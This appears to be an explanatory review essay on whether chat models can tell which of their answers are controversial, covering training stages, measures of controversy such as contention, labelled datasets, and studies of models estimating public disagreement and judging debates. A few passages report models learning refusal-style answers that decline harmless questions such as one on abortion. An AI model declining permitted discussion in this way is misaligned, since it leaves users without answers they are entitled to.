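# Can a Language Model Judge Which of Its Own Answers Are Controversial?

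## How a chat model is trained, and the question about its judgement

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer requests in conversation. When a user asks at what temperature water boils, a chat model gives a number. When the user asks "Should abortion be legal?", it often lays out the main positions without choosing one. When the user asks it to draft a threatening letter to an abortion clinic, it declines. Nobody labelled these three requests for it in advance, and people type such a wide range of requests that nobody could have labelled more than a small fraction of them.

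*How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how ChatGPT's developers dealt with this problem. Human reviewers rate possible answers to a range of example requests, following guidelines that outline a few categories, and the model generalises from their ratings to requests that no reviewer saw. One guideline was to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". As worded, it does not specify which topics are controversial. A reviewer can judge that from ordinary knowledge of the world, since an answer is controversial when some of the relevant people accept it and others reject it with conviction. The model also has to tell which topics are controversial, and several quite different parts of its training could have enabled it to do so.

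### What each stage could teach

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. They then feed it large bodies of text so that it learns to continue them, as the recent textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model is not yet much use in conversation, because it might continue "Should abortion be legal?" with an essay, a forum argument or more exam questions. All of these follow such questions somewhere in its training text, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that base models reproduce the patterns in that text indiscriminately.

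A model can learn from those patterns that people disagree about abortion, what each side tends to claim, and which words each side uses. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented models and used other language models to classify the documents. On average, 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents leaned recognisably left or right, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the documents used in later stages. The pretraining collections are also larger by orders of magnitude, so nearly all the political argument a model is trained on comes from pretraining.

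Ceron and colleagues also put 239 political statements, taken from European voting-advice tools, to the models themselves. For Olmo 3, the only model whose later training data they could examine too, the base version already leaned the same way as the finished version across eight policy issues, though some of its leanings were too weak to be statistically significant. The correlation between the documents' stance and the model's was 0.92 for the base version and 0.96 after fine-tuning. These figures deserve some caution because they cover only eight issues and base models answer erratically, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim that the data caused the stances. They also measured which side a model takes, not whether it can tell that an issue is disputed. A model could lean left on migration without recognising that migration is disputed, or recognise the dispute without leaning either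 way.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next: more training, now on example requests paired with good answers. If the examples meet questions like the one about abortion with a survey of positions, the model will tend to produce surveys. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, watched this happen. They took base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and fine-tuned each on one of two public collections of example answers. At intervals they stopped to ask 550 questions on eleven disputed subjects, abortion among them, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. (Two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 92 per cent.)

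One collection, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Of its examples relevant to the test questions, 72.3 per cent were neutral. The other, Alpaca, consists of answers that a model generated to teach general instruction-following, and 67 per cent of its relevant examples were supportive. Neither collection was compiled to teach a way of answering political questions, but the models followed the examples they were trained on. On immigration, the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat and by one point with Alpaca. The WildChat shift was essentially complete within the first tenth of the training.

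Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat examples into finer categories and found that only 38 per cent were balanced discussions. The other 62 per cent were refusal-style answers, which declined, wholly or partly, to do what the user asked. So a model that is "neutral" on abortion after this training may have learned to decline the question, possibly by copying an older model from a different company.

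It is also hard to tell from the outside why a model has refused. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares models that decline because they lack the knowledge with models that decline because the request is unsafe. The two kinds of refusal largely share one internal representation, and features specific to each emerge sharply only in the last layers of the network. Declining to discuss abortion fits neither kind very well, since the facts are available and the discussion harms nobody.

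After fine-tuning, developers pay people, called raters, to score or compare a model's answers. (OpenAI's "reviewers" are raters.) A rater might see two answers to "Should abortion be legal?", one arguing that it should and one setting out the positions, and mark the better one. Developers use the accumulated choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer on how well raters would like it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as inferring a hidden scale of quality from noisy judgements by people who may not share one standard. In the abortion example, raters who apply a rule about balance will push the scores towards the answer that sets out the positions, while raters who apply their own convictions will split. A record of which answer won does not show which of these happened.

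In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, reinforcement learning could in principle spread a habit of hedging from a few hundred rated topics to thousands of others. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation.

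Companies began using this kind of human feedback early on to keep chatbots away from controversy. For *LaMDA* (2022), Google's dialogue model, raters labelled 48,348 chatbot utterances for safety, and the separate instructions for judging factual claims were to choose "Not Sure" if a claim was debated or controversial. Kopytoff (2023), writing in *Fortune*, summed up the goal of OpenAI's newly published guidelines for ChatGPT as avoiding anything controversial or giving facts instead of opinions.

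How much preference data add on a topic like abortion is less certain than this history suggests. When Bhatia and colleagues trained their WildChat-tuned Llama model on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference collection, the neutral share of its answers on abortion fell by between 5 and 13 points, depending on the method. The paired answers in such collections differ mostly in length, tone and style, so they carry little information about stance. The team then built its own collection of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a given position and one against it. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs cut the neutral share on abortion by about 85 points, and the model took whichever side the researchers had marked as preferred. The training changed how the model answered, but it is hard to believe that it also removed the information that people disagree about abortion.

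Reinforcement learning with a reward model, run on the same pairs, moved the same model by no more than one point, which Bhatia and colleagues put down to the penalty for straying. That resistance is not a fixed property of the method. For models that had started from Alpaca, it shifted about a third of the answers on abortion from support or neutrality to opposition when opposition was the preferred side. (The paper prints identical shifts for two different Alpaca-tuned models, so one set may be a copying slip.)

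These are small models, and commercial ones go through far more elaborate training, but the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in Gemini in 2026. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored very close to the released ones on a range of safety tests, including how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. The team does not extend the finding to other developers' models, and its tests covered safety, not political hedging. A follow-up from Google DeepMind found that deleting the example answers that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait, so tracing a habit to fine-tuning does not identify the examples responsible for it.

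Developers also write principles for a model's conduct and train the model to follow them, with partial success. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it.

The system prompt comes last. It is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, and it can have a large effect on the answers without changing the model's parameters. To produce their opposed answers, Bhatia and colleagues gave a Qwen model a system prompt telling it that it held a strong view for or against some position. One of their questions asked what the major debates over reproductive rights in the United States are, which calls for a survey of views. The model described itself as a pro-choice advocate under one prompt and went straight to the case that life begins at conception under the other. Testing a chat product through its public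 interface therefore tests the trained model and its system prompt together, and a hedged answer on abortion could come from either.

### Four abilities

To ask whether a model can tell which of its answers are controversial is to ask about at least four abilities.

- **Recognising that people disagree** about a topic: treating "Should abortion be legal?" differently from a question about the year of a court ruling.
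- **Foreseeing how a particular answer will be received**: which readers would accept this paragraph on abortion, and which would reject it.
- **Predicting one's own conduct**, or self-prediction: forecasting, before answering, whether one will answer, hedge or refuse.
- **Acting on any of these**: actually giving the balanced answer, the warning or the refusal.

It would be convenient if they came as a package. There is decent evidence that they do not.

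A model may recognize that a topic is disputed without foreseeing objections to its own answer. *The politics of AI*, a 2023 Brookings commentary, describes tests that included asking ChatGPT, in separate queries, whether Biden and Trump were good presidents. Both responses opened by professing neutrality, which suits a disputed topic, but the one about Biden went on to list some of his "notable accomplishments", while the one about Trump listed none. Trump's supporters would predictably object to that difference. The example is not conclusive, because ChatGPT never saw the two answers side by side and might have predicted the objection correctly if asked.

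Foresight without self-prediction is easier to find, since a reward model has exactly that. It estimates how raters will receive an answer about abortion, but it writes no answers and so has no conduct of its own to forecast. Chat models show a related gap. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four of them rate how harmful a request was and forecast whether they would refuse it, then put the same request to them in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 forecast worst on requests in the "likely harmful" band, where it was wrong 20.7 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for borderline ones. Nearly all its mistakes ran in one direction: it forecast a refusal and then complied. It could see that a request was the sort of thing people object to, and still misjudge what it would do about it. (Gondil's requests concern harm, so the result carries over to controversy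 only by analogy.)

In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly forecast its own behaviour in 95.7 per cent of cases. The forecasts did not influence its answers, because the model answered in a fresh conversation, with no memory of its forecast. Gondil proposes that a surrounding system use the forecasts to pass low-confidence cases to a human reviewer. The experiment could not test whether a model would use its own doubts sensibly if it had access to them while answering.

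A model can also hedge without having the other three abilities. A small model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's refusals will decline a question about abortion fairly reliably, but it may be unable to identify who disagrees with whom or predict how either side would take the refusal. Hedging is the easiest of the four abilities to observe from outside, but it is weak evidence for the other three.

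## What makes an answer controversial

A controversial answer must divide the relevant people, and they must hold their views strongly. Simpler definitions are too broad. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) cites Leibniz's definition of a controversy as any question over which people hold contrary opinions. The philosopher Marcelo Dascal called that definition "clearly insufficient". Chen and Berger, who studied whether controversy is good for business, added that people must hold the opposing views strongly.

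*SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a dataset, ChaosNLI, that suggests why the addition is needed. For each item, a hundred raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, such as a photo caption. The dataset's purpose is to record how they disagree, but hardly anyone would argue with a stranger over the answer.

Dori-Hacohen and her co-authors treat controversy as depending on the group of people considered. They complain that most earlier work in computer science treated it as one quantity for the whole world, if it defined the word at all. In a companion paper, *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan propose replacing "Is climate change controversial?" with "Is climate change controversial to a particular group?"

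### Offensive, harmful, uncertain and sensitive answers

Four other properties often accompany controversy, and each can occur without it.

An answer can be offensive, harmful, uncertain or sensitive without being controversial. If a chat model opens a pancake recipe by calling the user an idiot, the answer is offensive but does no serious harm, and readers would object to it whatever their views. A polite assurance that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix is harmful, and nobody who knows the chemistry would defend it. An estimate of the number of fish in a particular lake is uncertain, but people don't divide into opposing sides over it. A parent who asks how to tell a small child that her grandmother has died needs a sensitive answer, and most people would accept one that recommended honesty and simple words.

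The proposal to raise taxes on the rich to lower the interest on student loans is an example of controversy without the other four. People can state it politely, it endangers nobody, no missing fact would settle it, and few people find it painful to discuss. Users of iSideWith, an American voting-advice website, split almost evenly over it in 2014, according to Dori-Hacohen and colleagues.

Many topics have several of these properties. Abortion, for example, is both controversial and sensitive. But each property calls for a different response. A warning suits the bleach question and tact suits the bereaved family, while presenting two sides helps in neither case.

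### The topic and the answer

Abortion is one of the most disputed topics in the United States, but campaigners on both sides would accept the answer "Abortion law varies by state." For this reason, Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues (2023) labelled questions instead of topics in *DELPHI*, a dataset from Apple.

Even a single question can be too broad to label as simply controversial or uncontroversial. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) gives the example "What is the effect of aspartame?" A full answer lists several effects of the sweetener, and sources agree on some but contest others. In *Societal Controversies in Wikipedia Articles* (2019), Borra, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues built a tool that uses the edit history around each link in an article to find which parts editors fought over, and when.

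A dull topic can also produce a fierce dispute. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013) ranked articles by how persistently editors undid one another's work. A list of World Wrestling Entertainment employees came fourth in the English edition, between Muhammad and global warming. A model that flagged only famously divisive subjects would miss that list.

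### Measuring division

Suppose ten people rate an answer from −2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong acceptance). The mean is 0 if all ten give 0, and also if five give −2 and five give +2. An answer that leaves everyone indifferent can therefore have the same mean as one that sharply divides them.

The variance, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, separates the two cases. Ten ratings at the mean give a variance of 0, and ten ratings 2 points away from it give (10 × 2²) / 10 = 4, the highest value possible on this scale.

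Dori-Hacohen and colleagues use a different measure, contention, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from a named population hold conflicting stances. Let *p* be the share who accept an answer and *q* the share who reject it. Someone with no stance doesn't conflict with anyone. The chance of drawing one person from each side is 2*pq*, which is at most one half. Dividing by that maximum gives a score of 4*pq*, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows both measures applied to ten raters, with a rating of 0 treated as no stance.

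| Ten ratings | Mean | Variance | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five at −2, five at +2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Five at −1, five at +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One at −2, nine at +2 | 1.6 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Two at −2, two at +2, six at 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

When everybody rates at one extreme or the other, the variance is exactly four times the contention. Otherwise, this ratio may not hold. Five mild acceptances and five mild rejections give the maximum contention but a variance of only 1. If four people disagree strongly and six are neutral, the variance is slightly higher than if one person strongly dissents from nine enthusiasts, but the contention is less than half as high. Since the definition of controversy requires both division and conviction, reporting how many people are on each side and how strongly they feel is safer than relying on variance or contention alone.

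Counting people with no stance can change the result a great deal. For the 2016 American presidential election, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculate a contention of 0.89 between supporters of the two main candidates. When they add the 41 per cent of eligible voters who did not vote, contention falls to 0.31.

Neither measure accounts for how important the topic is. In February 2015 a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because some people saw it as black and blue and others as white and gold. Responses to a BuzzFeed poll, 3.5 million in all, split about two to one, which gives a contention of 0.88, almost the same as for the election. The 2017 paper therefore proposes importance as another dimension of controversy. Jang and colleagues estimate importance as the share of a population that a topic affects, then multiply it by contention.

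Including importance in the definition of controversy is sensible for ranking public debates. For judging answers, it seems better to treat importance as a reason to take care, because people can disagree widely about an unimportant answer. Whichever colours a chat model had named for the viral photo of a dress in 2015, at least about a third of those who voted would have disagreed.

### Hard cases

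A claim can be settled among experts and still be controversial among the public. In surveys from 2014, 98 per cent of the members of a large American scientific association said that humans had evolved, while 31 per cent of American adults said that humans had existed in their present form from the beginning. If everyone else in each group took the opposite view, contention over human evolution was about 0.08 among the scientists and 0.86 among the public.

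The definition leaves open which group is relevant, and this depends on the purpose. Experts matter most if the user wants to know what is true, and the public matters if a developer wants to foresee complaints. An answer that hedges by presenting both positions can also be controversial. For example, many biologists would reject with conviction an answer that gave creationism as much space as evolution.

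A view can also be controversial in one country and not in another. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of one model's political answers, points out that gun control is controversial in the United States but barely debated in Denmark. In the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, 51.9 per cent of voters in the United Kingdom as a whole chose to leave, which gives a contention of 1.00 after rounding. In Gibraltar, 95.9 per cent voted to remain in the same referendum, which gives a contention of 0.16.

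Wikipedia's language editions show the same thing on a larger scale. Using data from 2010, Yasseri and colleagues found that 67 of the 100 most contested articles in English were not among the most contested in German, French or Spanish. Only the articles on Jesus and homeopathy made the list in all four languages. If a chat model gives the same answer to users everywhere, there is no single population by which to judge whether that answer is controversial.

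Contention is low both before a dispute begins and after it ends. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues follow Gallup's polls on legalising marijuana, which fewer than 20 per cent of Americans supported in the early 1970s. They call contention in those years low, but it was only relatively low, since a split of 20 to 80 per cent still scores 0.64. Support for legal marijuana and for same-sex marriage passed 50 per cent around 2012, when contention peaked, and contention then began to fall as the majorities grew. The formula gives 20 per cent and 80 per cent support the same score, so only the date shows whether a dispute is starting or ending. This could matter for language models, because their training text mixes arguments from many years.

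### How researchers labelled controversy before 2025

Sun and colleagues started with a collection of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, released publicly in 2017. Over 90 per cent were plainly uncontroversial ("How do reciprocating pumps work?"). To avoid wasting their raters' time on these, they had GPT-3.5 score 483,007 questions for controversy from 1 to 5, then sampled about a third of those that scored 4 or 5 and fewer than 2 per cent of the rest. They also had GPT-3.5 screen the sample for harmful content, which they regard as separate from controversy.

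Each of 29,201 questions went to five human raters, who judged how likely it was to evoke a strong emotional reaction from the general public and how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions on it. "Does God exist?" rates high on both. "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" attracts many opinions but little emotion, while "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" evokes strong emotion but little disagreement. "Is the Earth flat?" rates low on both. The team labelled a question controversial if it averaged at least 4.0 on both ratings, and 2,281 questions (7.8 per cent) did.

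The raters did not agree very well. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, was about 0.35 for both ratings. Part of the disagreement must come from the task. The raters were guessing the opinions of a public in the "Western world" rather than reporting their own, so the labels are predictions of how divided that public is. Averaging then discards the raters' disagreement. For example, scores of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 average 3.8, and the question is dropped. The raters were all native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in Western Europe. The team suggests putting an expiry date on the labels.

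The sampling may have left a larger gap. Raters found 84 controversial questions among the 4,772 that GPT-3.5 had scored 3 or lower. Scaled up to the whole collection, this implies that GPT-3.5 gave low scores to nearly half of all the controversial questions, though 84 is a small number to extrapolate from. The dataset contains very few of these low-scoring controversial questions.

Debate websites are a free source of labels. On Kialo, users build a debate as a tree, with a claim at the root, arguments for and against it, and further arguments for and against those. One root claim is that every human should have the right and means to decide when and how to die. *AI in the Gray* (Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) tests ChatGPT and other models on about 2,900 popular Kialo debates. The median debate had 52 arguments, and in the vast majority of debates, between 40 and 60 per cent of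 the arguments were supportive.

A debate can look balanced on Kialo even when nearly everyone outside the site is on one side. Kialo's moderators check that each argument is relevant and that nobody has already made it, so a reason that millions of people share counts once, as does a reason that only one user thought of.

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, a paper from a Google project, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) call a topic controversial if it has no agreed factual answer, whether it concerns a baseball rivalry or the choice of a religion. They took 72 topics from ProCon, a site run by Britannica. ProCon's editors choose topics they think are worth debating, but the site doesn't record how many people take each side. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some disputes have more than two sides.

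Wikipedia is the source of both a measure of controversy and a rule for handling it. The measure, which Yasseri and colleagues used for their ranking, starts from pairs of editors who have each undone the other's work on an article. A pair's weight is the number of edits made by its less active member. The score is the sum of these weights, excluding the heaviest pair, multiplied by the number of editors. The heaviest pair is excluded so that a feud between two editors isn't mistaken for a wider controversy. An article with 20 editors and three pairs weighing 50, 10 and 5 would score 20 × (10 + 5) = 300.

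This measure counts what editors do, so it misses disagreements that never lead to an edit. Wikipedia's official label is also based on conduct. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) explains that a "contentious topic" is one that has attracted heightened disruptive editing, which allows administrators to impose extra restrictions.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule requires editors to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors describe disputes without taking sides and state uncontested facts plainly. Neither public opinion nor the editors' own opinions affect the weighting. An article about the Earth can therefore leave out the flat-Earth view, and a poll showing that many people doubt evolution is no reason to present it as doubtful. The rule counts only disagreement among people whose views appear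 in reliable sources, so it is poor at predicting who will be angry about an answer.

Chang and colleagues adapted the rule for chatbots, which should acknowledge that there is no single true answer and then set out the main perspectives. But their training examples always gave each side the same number of arguments. That makes sense for a question like "Should abortion be legal?", but it drops the requirement of proportion, which keeps a fringe view from appearing to be half of the debate.

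*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has this difficulty. It combines Apple's controversial questions with others and attaches several viewpoints to each of 2,941 questions. For "How do crop circles form?", one viewpoint is that extraterrestrial beings leave them. Three raters checked whether each viewpoint was grounded in a source document and addressed the question from a particular perspective. The raters agreed fairly well, but they weren't asked how many people hold each viewpoint.

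### Newer datasets

Researchers have continued to build such collections since 2025, often using language models for work that people did for Apple. *VAL-Bench* (2025) is far larger than its predecessors, with 114,745 pairs of opposed prompts. It drew on Wikipedia sections under headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals" and used Google's Gemma 3 model to filter out those that did not concern a divisive issue. Not all scandals are divisive, so the selection depends heavily on Gemma's filtering.

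*MillStone* (2025) also uses ProCon, taking 107 American debates from the site. Some of the site's questions, such as "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?", lean to one side, so the researchers had a Gemini model reword them neutrally. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a small new set of historical, political and religious disputes. It leaves out strongly moral claims for which supporting arguments are hard to find, such as "It is good to harm somebody without reason."

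*Consensus or Conflict?* comes closest to labelling answers as controversial. Human annotators marked which pairs of answers to a question conflict, but a conflict between two sources does not show how many readers agree with each.

Newer datasets also reuse older labels. *ConflictScore* (2026) reuses several public collections with their labels unchanged, including ConflictingQA (2024). ConflictingQA's creators used GPT-4 to propose the contentious questions. They then used GPT-4 and Claude Instant to decide which side each web document took, and kept the documents on which the two models agreed. They reported no figure for human agreement with those labels. A chat model that does well on them agrees with GPT-4 and Claude Instant, which is rather weak evidence that it can identify where people disagree.

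## Whether models recognise that people disagree

The most direct test is to show a model a question and ask how controversial it is. Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score Quora questions this way while building the DELPHI dataset, and human raters then judged a sample of the questions without seeing the scores. The comparison was a by-product of that work, but unlike several later tests, it covers both disputed and undisputed questions.

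| GPT-3.5's score | Questions people rated | Questions people found controversial | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,395 | 17 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1,595 | 11 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1,782 | 56 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 17,509 | 1,366 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 6,919 | 831 | 12.0% |

A question that GPT-3.5 gave the top score of 5 was about ten times as likely to meet the human criterion as one it scored 1, but 88 per cent of the questions scored 5 still failed it. If we scale up the figures in the table to the whole Quora collection and draw one controversial and one uncontroversial question at random, GPT-3.5 would give the controversial one the higher score about 75 per cent of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

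Some of the shortfall comes from how the model was assessed. The criterion was strict, the raters often disagreed among themselves, and a question that narrowly missed the cut-off counts against the model. GPT-3.5 was also somewhat inconsistent. When the collection contained two wordings of the same question, it gave both the same score only 72 per cent of the time.

Sun and colleagues then put the controversial questions to several chat models and counted how often an answer began "As an AI language model", which they took as an acknowledgement of controversy. GPT-3.5 began that way 84.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4 46.8 per cent. But a grader model found that GPT-4 covered the opposing views in 99 per cent of its answers and GPT-3.5 in 90 per cent, so the opening phrase seems to reflect a model's style more than its recognition of controversy. The paper names GPT-3.5 as the grader in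 one place and GPT-4 in another, so one of the two graded its own answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues relied on a similar sign. In May 2023 they put about 2,800 Kialo questions to six OpenAI models and Bing's chatbot, and found that plain yes-or-no answers generally became rarer from one OpenAI release to the next. They interpreted this as a growing understanding of controversy. That interpretation does not fit well with the results for text-davinci-003, a late release that took sides freely, or for Bing's chatbot, which ran on the more advanced GPT-4 but gave more yes-or-no answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

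A larger difficulty is that every Kialo question is debatable. A model that disclaimed opinions on everything, including settled facts, would seem to recognise disagreement as well as one that could pick out the disputed questions. Outright refusals would be even less informative today, since six recent models declined to discuss frequently challenged books in only 0.07 per cent of the tests in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026). The models did, however, adjust their warnings to the type of book.

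GPT-4 passed an easier labelling test. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used it to propose controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The 562 human annotators rated questions on its controversial topics as significantly more controversial than those on its uncontroversial topics. But GPT-4 chose its own examples, such as euthanasia as controversial and national parks as uncontroversial, so it never had to classify borderline cases.

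### Predicting how people divide

Predicting how far particular groups diverge over a question is harder than labelling the question controversial. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, using two international surveys: a 2013 Pew survey covering eight moral topics in 39 countries, and the 2017 to 2020 World Values Survey, covering 19 topics in 55 countries. They compared the probability a model gave to sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with the probability it gave to the same sentence with "never" instead of "always". They used the difference as the model's estimate of moral opinion in that country. If a model tracks disagreement, its estimates should vary widely between countries on the same topics as the survey averages do.

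None of the five models reliably recognised which topics countries disagree on. On the World Values Survey topics, the correlation between the survey's variances and the model's was slightly negative for all five. On the Pew topics, the correlation reached 0.62 for GPT-2 Large and 0.61 for BLOOM, but with only eight topics neither figure is statistically significant. The models also understated how much countries differ. The average variance on the Pew topics was 0.138 in the survey and at most 0.032 in any model. In a further test, the models completed a sentence about whether two countries judged a topic similarly or differently, and they were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve.

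This is very weak evidence about current systems, because the largest model compared was GPT-2 Large, which dates from 2019 and has 774 million parameters. For the World Values Survey, the team replaced missing answers with zero on a 1-to-10 scale, which lowers the average of any country where many people declined to answer. Variance between countries also misses division within them. If every country were evenly split over euthanasia, the national averages would match and the method would treat euthanasia as a topic people agree on.

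Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) provides better evidence on recent models. Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer surveys as a "digital twin" of each real member of an American panel, using what they knew of that person's background and politics. They compared its answers with the members' own on nearly 300 questions. The simulated percentages were off by 12 points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions.

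The errors often made the public look more united than it is. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98 per cent of simulated Americans answered that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42 per cent of real Americans. Questions about Donald Trump's character show two ways that simulated answers can fail to reproduce disagreement. The table gives the percentage of adults who chose each answer when asked how well a phrase describes him.

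| Phrase and respondents | Very well | Fairly well | Not too well | Not at all well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stands up for what he believes in", real | 38 | 27 | 14 | 21 |
| "Stands up for what he believes in", simulated | 39 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| "Keeps his promises", real | 16 | 22 | 21 | 40 |
| "Keeps his promises", simulated | 5 | 48 | 44 | 3 |

On whether Trump stands up for his beliefs, real adults split 65 to 35, a contention of 0.91, while the simulated adults all said that he does, a contention of 0. On whether he keeps his promises, the simulated adults split 53 to 47, and their contention of 1.00 is close to the real 0.93. But the model understated how strongly people held their views on this second question, as 56 per cent of real adults chose one of the two extreme answers, against 8 per cent of the simulated ones.

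The model understated some kinds of disagreement, but *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In January 2026, for example, the real gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of Trump was 66 points, while the simulated gap was 81, mainly because the model had 88 per cent of Republicans approving instead of 72. This also made Republicans look more united than they were.

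Public opinion can also change after a model's training data end. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), Trump's real approval rating fell from 37 to 34 per cent between January and April, while the simulated rating was 46 per cent both times. Pew had last measured one that high in early 2025.

Claude Opus 4.6 may have a better picture of American opinion than this result suggests. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain background favour a policy. The best guess for each person is that they favour it, so a model that guesses this way will report 100 per cent support. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the opposite expectation as one reason for using digital twins, that individual answers would vary more than a single estimate for the whole group. But *ChronoCulture* (2026), a test of whether models can predict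 survey answers from different years, cites comparisons in which asking a model directly for the percentages worked better than questioning simulated people one by one. Some of the missing disagreement may therefore come from asking the model to role-play individuals.

Some of it may also come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. *SimBench* (2025) compared how well 13 base models and their instruction-tuned versions predicted people's answers to questions. Tuning improved the predictions where most people gave the same answer and worsened them where people were divided. The paper's explanation is that tuning rewards a single best response, which encourages a model to discard the spread of opinion in its training text. If so, the training that teaches a model to present both sides of a dispute can also make it worse at estimating how many people take each side.

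*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash matched those of individual human raters. The models labelled comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. Disagreement among the raters was by far the strongest predictor of a mismatch, while their gender, race and education mattered little. Much of this effect arises because the model gives each text only one label. If ten raters split five to five, that label can match only five of them, however well the model anticipates the split.

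Having the model predict what proportion of raters would apply a label is more informative. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out a problem in scoring such predictions. If 20 per cent of raters call a comment toxic and the model predicts 80 per cent, it has the exact amount of disagreement but the wrong majority. That model would recognise that people disagree, but would badly misjudge how they would receive an answer that took a side.

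There is little evidence from recent models. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises the latest work as showing that models only partly reproduce patterns of human disagreement, and that results vary by model. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that there are still relatively few attempts to predict disagreement from the text itself.

### Judging between two sides

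A model that recognises that people disagree about a question might hesitate to say which answer is better. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 900 questions from ten datasets. Each question had two defensible answers. For four of the datasets, the researchers had records of how individual people answered, and they generally kept questions on which no more than 70 per cent chose the same answer. For the other six, they had no such records and relied on other grounds for treating the questions as unsettled.

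The researchers tested Mistral 7B, two Llama 3.1 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o in several roles. When answering, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. When judging, it read a short argument for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and chose the better one or declared a tie. In a variant, it scored each argument separately out of ten. In a debate, two copies argued for three rounds and a third chose a winner or declared a tie. They counted "debatable", ties and equal scores as neutral.

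The models were generally most neutral when answering questions, especially controversial ones. All five were significantly less neutral when comparing two arguments side by side, and neutrality also fell in most debates. As judges, the models tended to side with "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, where the evidence is mixed. They relied on constitutional precedent when judging arguments about citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants.

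Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training may have created "only a facade of neutrality", but this goes beyond what their experiment shows. The judges had instructions to compare the arguments for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and a judge at a school debating competition can name a winner without thinking that the motion is settled. When the models scored arguments separately, their scores seemed to depend more on reasoning and presentation than on which side an argument took. However, the share of ties in debates depended mostly on which model judged and hardly at all on which model argued, which Radharapu and colleagues take as a sign that the judges had leanings of their own.

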